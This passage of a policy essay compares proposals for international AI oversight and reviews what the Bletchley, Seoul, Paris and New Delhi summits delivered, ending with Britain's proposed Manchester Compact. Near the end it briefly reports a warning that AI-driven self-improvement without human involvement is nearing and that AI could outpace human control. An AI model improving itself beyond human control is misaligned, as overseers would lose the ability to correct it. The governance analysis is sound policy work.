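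Civil aviation already works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits how well governments oversee their airlines. If American officials find that a country falls short, they can bar its airlines from operating in the United States. Trager and colleagues would apply the same pressure to AI. Certified countries would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

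They would go further and make these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Normally, governments have to find the political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, and each would rather leave that to others. Here punishment would be the default, and a government that wanted to avoid it would have to get the rules changed. But if a major market left, others might follow.

The main reason for countries to inspect their own AI companies is to protect secrets. An inspector checking the most advanced models might learn how to build them, and Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to discover nuclear secrets. If American officials inspect American companies, fewer foreigners see anything sensitive. Smaller countries without the necessary experts could ask the international organisation to inspect companies for them.

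But a national regulator may be too lenient with its own companies, especially if the government thinks it is in a race. An outside certifier could read the country's laws and interview its officials and still miss a secret training run. Belfield's agency would be better placed to find one because it would monitor companies and data centres directly, but that would also make it harder to set up.

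Belfield calls the difference a spectrum, which seems right. The remote monitoring he proposes could give an international body some direct evidence while revealing little about how a model works. He sees a sharper difference over enforcement, pointing out that the aviation, shipping and financial bodies on which Trager and colleagues based their plan are not backed by a non-proliferation treaty. But their plan includes controls on chip exports, so the two proposals are closer on enforcement than he suggests.

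Belfield differs more from Trager and colleagues over speed. Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to set milestones for the new system, with agreement on its structure within six months. Six months after Bletchley, the governments at Seoul were still planning how to define a severe risk. Belfield, writing after Seoul, allowed years or decades.

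## Where others disagree, and what later summits delivered

It is too early to say whether Belfield was right about his agency, given such a long timetable. But he attached dates to several of his smaller expectations, usually the date of the Paris summit. Other people also judged the summits as they happened, and some disagreed with him about what the meetings were good for.

### Bletchley as a good start

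Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day at Bletchley and thought the summit went well. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he concedes that the agreements had little detail and calls Sunak's decision to interview Elon Musk in public silly. But he compares the summit with no meeting, because nobody had offered a better one. Governments and companies held no such meeting in the early days of the internet, and he thinks people suffer cyberattacks and other online harms every day as a result.

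Martin's main reason for optimism is close to Belfield's idea of a hook. He argues that bureaucracies need deadlines, and that the big technology companies are as bureaucratic as governments. He also suggests that the British summit pushed the United States into publishing its AI policy when it did, which is more than Belfield claims.

In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, a piece for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Gill (2023) wrote that two weeks earlier the summit's announcements would have looked like the upper end of what was plausible. He still called the summit's aims narrow. He argued that technical and commercial forces drive AI and that governments were only trying to catch up. He thought the voluntary arrangements for studying new models could quickly become legal requirements in the United States and Europe.

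Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed an AI research programme at Cambridge, had more specific hopes. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023), published on the summit's first day by the centre where Belfield worked, he called the declaration an important step but said the test would be cooperation on concrete measures. He wanted the Seoul summit to produce a consensus on standards and monitoring, including which standards had to be international and which each country could set for itself. Six leading companies had published safety policies the week before Bletchley, and his team found that the policies still lacked key details.

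Ten months later, Belfield gave the summits roughly these same jobs. The Seoul summit produced only a plan to work on thresholds and a set of company promises. Belfield treated that as an early stage of a long process, but anyone who had shared Ó hÉigeartaigh's hopes could reasonably have been disappointed.

Martin disagrees more directly with Belfield's view that the main governments agreed to a remarkable degree about the risk. At Bletchley, Martin heard a polite but fundamental disagreement. Some people there feared human extinction, while others, including Meta's Yann LeCun and Nick Clegg, saw few serious downsides. Martin places himself somewhere in the middle, as a "securo-pragmatist". He expects AI to cause many separate problems, from disinformation to easier access to biological weapons, and thinks each can be managed with its own remedy.

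He worries that governments could misdirect their efforts on AI as they once did on cybersecurity, when they concentrated on preventing a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" and paid less attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale.

This weakens Belfield's claim less than it might seem to, because he was talking about national security, and even Martin's middle group worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons. His claim is weaker on the loss of human control, which the Seoul ministers had included among the dangers they meant to define.

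### The harms already here

Middleton and Innes wrote *AI-pocalypse?* for Labour Together, a think tank close to the Labour Party, which was then in opposition. They argued that technology was already changing British jobs and public services while Sunak's guests imagined future catastrophes. In their polling, 82% of voters were concerned about AI spreading misinformation, 73% about job losses and 72% about employers using AI to monitor or control people at work, with existential risk in fourth place.

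Ahmed (2023) made a related objection in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture?*, on the academic blog Crooked Timber. She argued that the summit's idea of safety left out harms that AI systems had already caused. They had denied people state benefits by mistake, produced hate speech and mistranslated the testimony of refugees, who then failed to get asylum.

This is a serious objection because these harms are already hurting people and can be identified without a forecast. A government also has a limited number of officials who understand AI, so assigning some to prepare for a biological attack leaves fewer to fix a faulty benefits system.

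But the poll doesn't settle what an international summit should discuss. Middleton and Innes mostly recommend things Britain could do alone, such as retraining workers and improving digital services, whereas a model that helps someone make a virus endangers every country. The dangers were also less distant than they suggested, since Clifford was worried about models due in 2024.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield writes that frontier AI is only part of the field and that he doesn't mean to imply the rest is unimportant. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in his comment on Bletchley, warning that work on frontier risks must not detract from dealing with harms to vulnerable communities.

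### What Paris changed

According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended the Paris summit. That was several times as many as at Bletchley. President Macron wanted to talk about opportunity, and France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments.

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the Paris summit had abandoned the purpose he had welcomed at Bletchley. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, he describes organisations hastily arranging hotel rooms to present work on security threats and company safety policies. The discussion of Bengio's report took place in a back room. JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit he wasn't there to talk about AI safety. Ó hÉigeartaigh admits he underestimated how quickly political priorities were changing.

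In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet called the Paris summit a setback for managing AI risk. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", yet the organisers sidelined the hundred scientists behind the report. Campos and Touzet were somewhat encouraged by Britain's refusal to sign the final statement, which they thought might mean it would defend what it had begun at Bletchley.

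Britain and the United States both refused to sign the text, for different reasons. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough on "harder questions around national security". The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. China was among the 61 countries and regional bodies that CSIS counted as signing.

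There is still a good case for a wider agenda. Martin had predicted after Bletchley that countries such as India, Brazil and Nigeria would want a greater say in what looked like an Anglo-American discussion. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, makes the case in defence of the summit India held a year after Paris. Many countries will use AI without building frontier models. They want to know who controls the computing power, whether models will work in their languages, and whether rules designed around the biggest developers will keep everyone else dependent on them. If a summit ignores those questions, most of the countries attending are there only to approve rules for a technology they have little share in.

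Campos and Touzet draw a historical comparison that also helps the defenders of Paris. In 1955, governments sent technical experts to a conference in Geneva on the civilian uses of nuclear power. Talking about the benefits gave Cold War rivals something productive to discuss, drew attention to nuclear safety and helped to create a lasting forum. The IAEA, which Belfield uses as a model, opened two years later. Belfield did not simply favour a narrow agenda, since he also thought that sharing the benefits of AI was an important focus for Paris.

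Paris did little for the wider agenda either. According to CSIS, the signatories agreed to launch a platform for AI in the public interest and a network to study AI's effect on jobs, and promised more work on the environment without substantial commitments. Ó hÉigeartaigh noticed that speakers said little about existing harms, which critics had also faulted Bletchley for neglecting.

The critics of the Paris summit disagree about what to do next. Campos and Touzet would try splitting the summits into one track on frontier AI and another on the public interest, and set up a new forum if that failed. Belfield's wide and narrow tracks divide the summits by membership rather than subject.

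Ó hÉigeartaigh would take safety and security out of the summit series. He thinks combining them with inclusion and economic growth would produce weaker agreements, and that the United States would more readily accept a process limited to the most advanced models. If he is right, the wide membership that Belfield valued is a reason to negotiate on safety and security elsewhere.

### What India agreed

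The fourth summit took place in New Delhi over five days in February 2026. It was the first in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. About 600,000 people attended, according to Carnegie India.

In the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), governments recognised the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures". They took note of a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful projects for other countries to copy, and principles for retraining workers. They described nearly all of these as voluntary, set no risk thresholds, and gave developers no duties.

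Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley Declaration, 14 in the Seoul leaders' declaration, six in the Paris statement and none in the New Delhi declaration. Counting words is a crude test, but here the result matches the content. An Indian working group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools for testing models. The New Delhi declaration includes what seems to be the same project under the name "Trusted AI Commons".

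The declaration had the widest support of the four. India's published list has 87 countries, including the United States, China, Britain and Russia. Singh and colleagues later counted 92, and rightly see this as a success for Indian diplomacy. But the United States and Britain probably found this declaration easier to sign than the Paris statement because it contained so little to object to. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) suggests that outside pressure had softened some provisions, and Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported criticism that the text was too generic to protect the public.

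Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, also promised in New Delhi to publish anonymised information on how people use their models, and to test the models better in neglected languages and cultures. These promises are useful, particularly for countries where English is not the main language, but they don't deal with the severe risks that companies had promised at Seoul to manage.

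### How Belfield's expectations turned out

Belfield's two texts on the summits both predate Paris, so they contain no verdict from him on any of this. His expectations from September 2024 have had mixed results:

| What Belfield expected or suggested | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bengio's full scientific report in time for Paris | Met |
| Company safety policies in time for Paris | Partly met |
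| Government proposals on risk thresholds before Paris | Unmet |
| Closer agreement between governments on the risks | Unmet |
| American scrutiny of frontier models under the executive order | Unmet |
| Safety institutes testing models and working as a network | Partly met |
| A summit every six to twelve months | Partly met |
| High-level, productive participation by China | Partly met |
| A permanent secretariat | Unmet, as far as the plans for the next summit show |
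| International standards developed through the summits | Not yet testable |

Bengio and more than a hundred other contributors published their report a week before the Paris summit. Many of the companies had also kept their promise to publish safety policies, according to CSIS, but none presented its policy at the summit. They showed new products instead. The French organisers had not scheduled any follow-up on the Seoul promises, so no company had to explain a missing or weak policy. Belfield had wanted a secretariat to do this follow-up.

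The lack of thresholds is the worst result for Belfield, because he expected governments to base their first common standards on them. CSIS mentions no threshold proposals among the Paris outcomes, and the New Delhi declaration doesn't cover them.

He had also expected evidence from the safety institutes to bring governments closer together, but an American election did more to change the discussion. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, which removed Belfield's main example of a national rule based on training compute. In New Delhi, the American delegation strongly opposed any mechanism for the global governance of AI. Singh and colleagues think the leading AI countries have little interest in a body like the IAEA.

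Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Their work is close to what Belfield planned for them, although the new names looked like a retreat. Singh and colleagues report that the institutes now test models for cyber and biological threats and help set international standards, with less attention to bias and freedom of speech. The network of institutes also survived the change of American president, at least at first, and the United States was chairing it when Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote after Paris. But neither the Paris nor the New Delhi summit turned the institutes' methods into agreed standards.

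The first three gaps between summits were about six, nine and twelve months. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the dates of the next summit as 21 and 22 June 2027, sixteen months after New Delhi. At the pace Belfield expected, a generation of frontier models could be released and superseded in that time.

Switzerland has appointed its own delegate for the summit, Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025. BAKOM, the Swiss communications office, mentions no permanent secretariat in its plans. There is some continuity between hosts, since Switzerland intends to work with the United Arab Emirates, which will host the 2028 summit (Swissinfo, 2026).

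China has signed the main texts from Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. Belfield noted in 2024 that it had committed to setting up a safety institute, and at Paris it announced a body with a similar purpose, though it works differently from the British and American institutes. Chinese experts at the Paris summit also called for cooperation on AI risks. But DGA Group found that Chinese participation in New Delhi was relatively low, while the American presence was large. China also committed to less by signing the later texts than it did in 2023, because they contain little about frontier risks.

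### Geneva and the Manchester Compact

The Geneva summit's theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", is broad enough to cover almost any agenda. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) reports that the people consulted were clearly frustrated with summits that produce principles but no implementation, and wanted Geneva to go beyond another declaration.

The summits also face more competition now from the United Nations, which offers a wider political forum than any of them. After Paris, some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for no more summits, and would rather rely on the UN and other existing bodies. In July 2026, the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, also in Geneva, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported.

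Britain is taking its own proposals to the G20, the group of major economies, which it will chair in 2027. Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister since July 2026, wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about the risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly;
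- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and that it stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This resembles the division of labour between institutes and politicians in Belfield's plan. The G20 has an advantage over both of his tracks because it brings the United States and China together in a fairly small group.

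But the guardrails are still only aims. Britain hasn't said how dangerous a model would have to be before a developer must stop, who the independent experts would answer to, or whether the compact would be binding. The compact would also need the support of the American government, which has rejected global governance of AI.

The institute told Burnham in a letter that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this had brought self-improvement without human involvement "a lot closer in recent months". It found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

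The British government intends to seek this agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Under Belfield's plan, governments would instead write national rules first and then use the summits to align them. In May 2023, he complained that Britain had no stick, carrot or standards. Burnham is now working on the standards, but a law to enforce them will have to wait until other countries agree.
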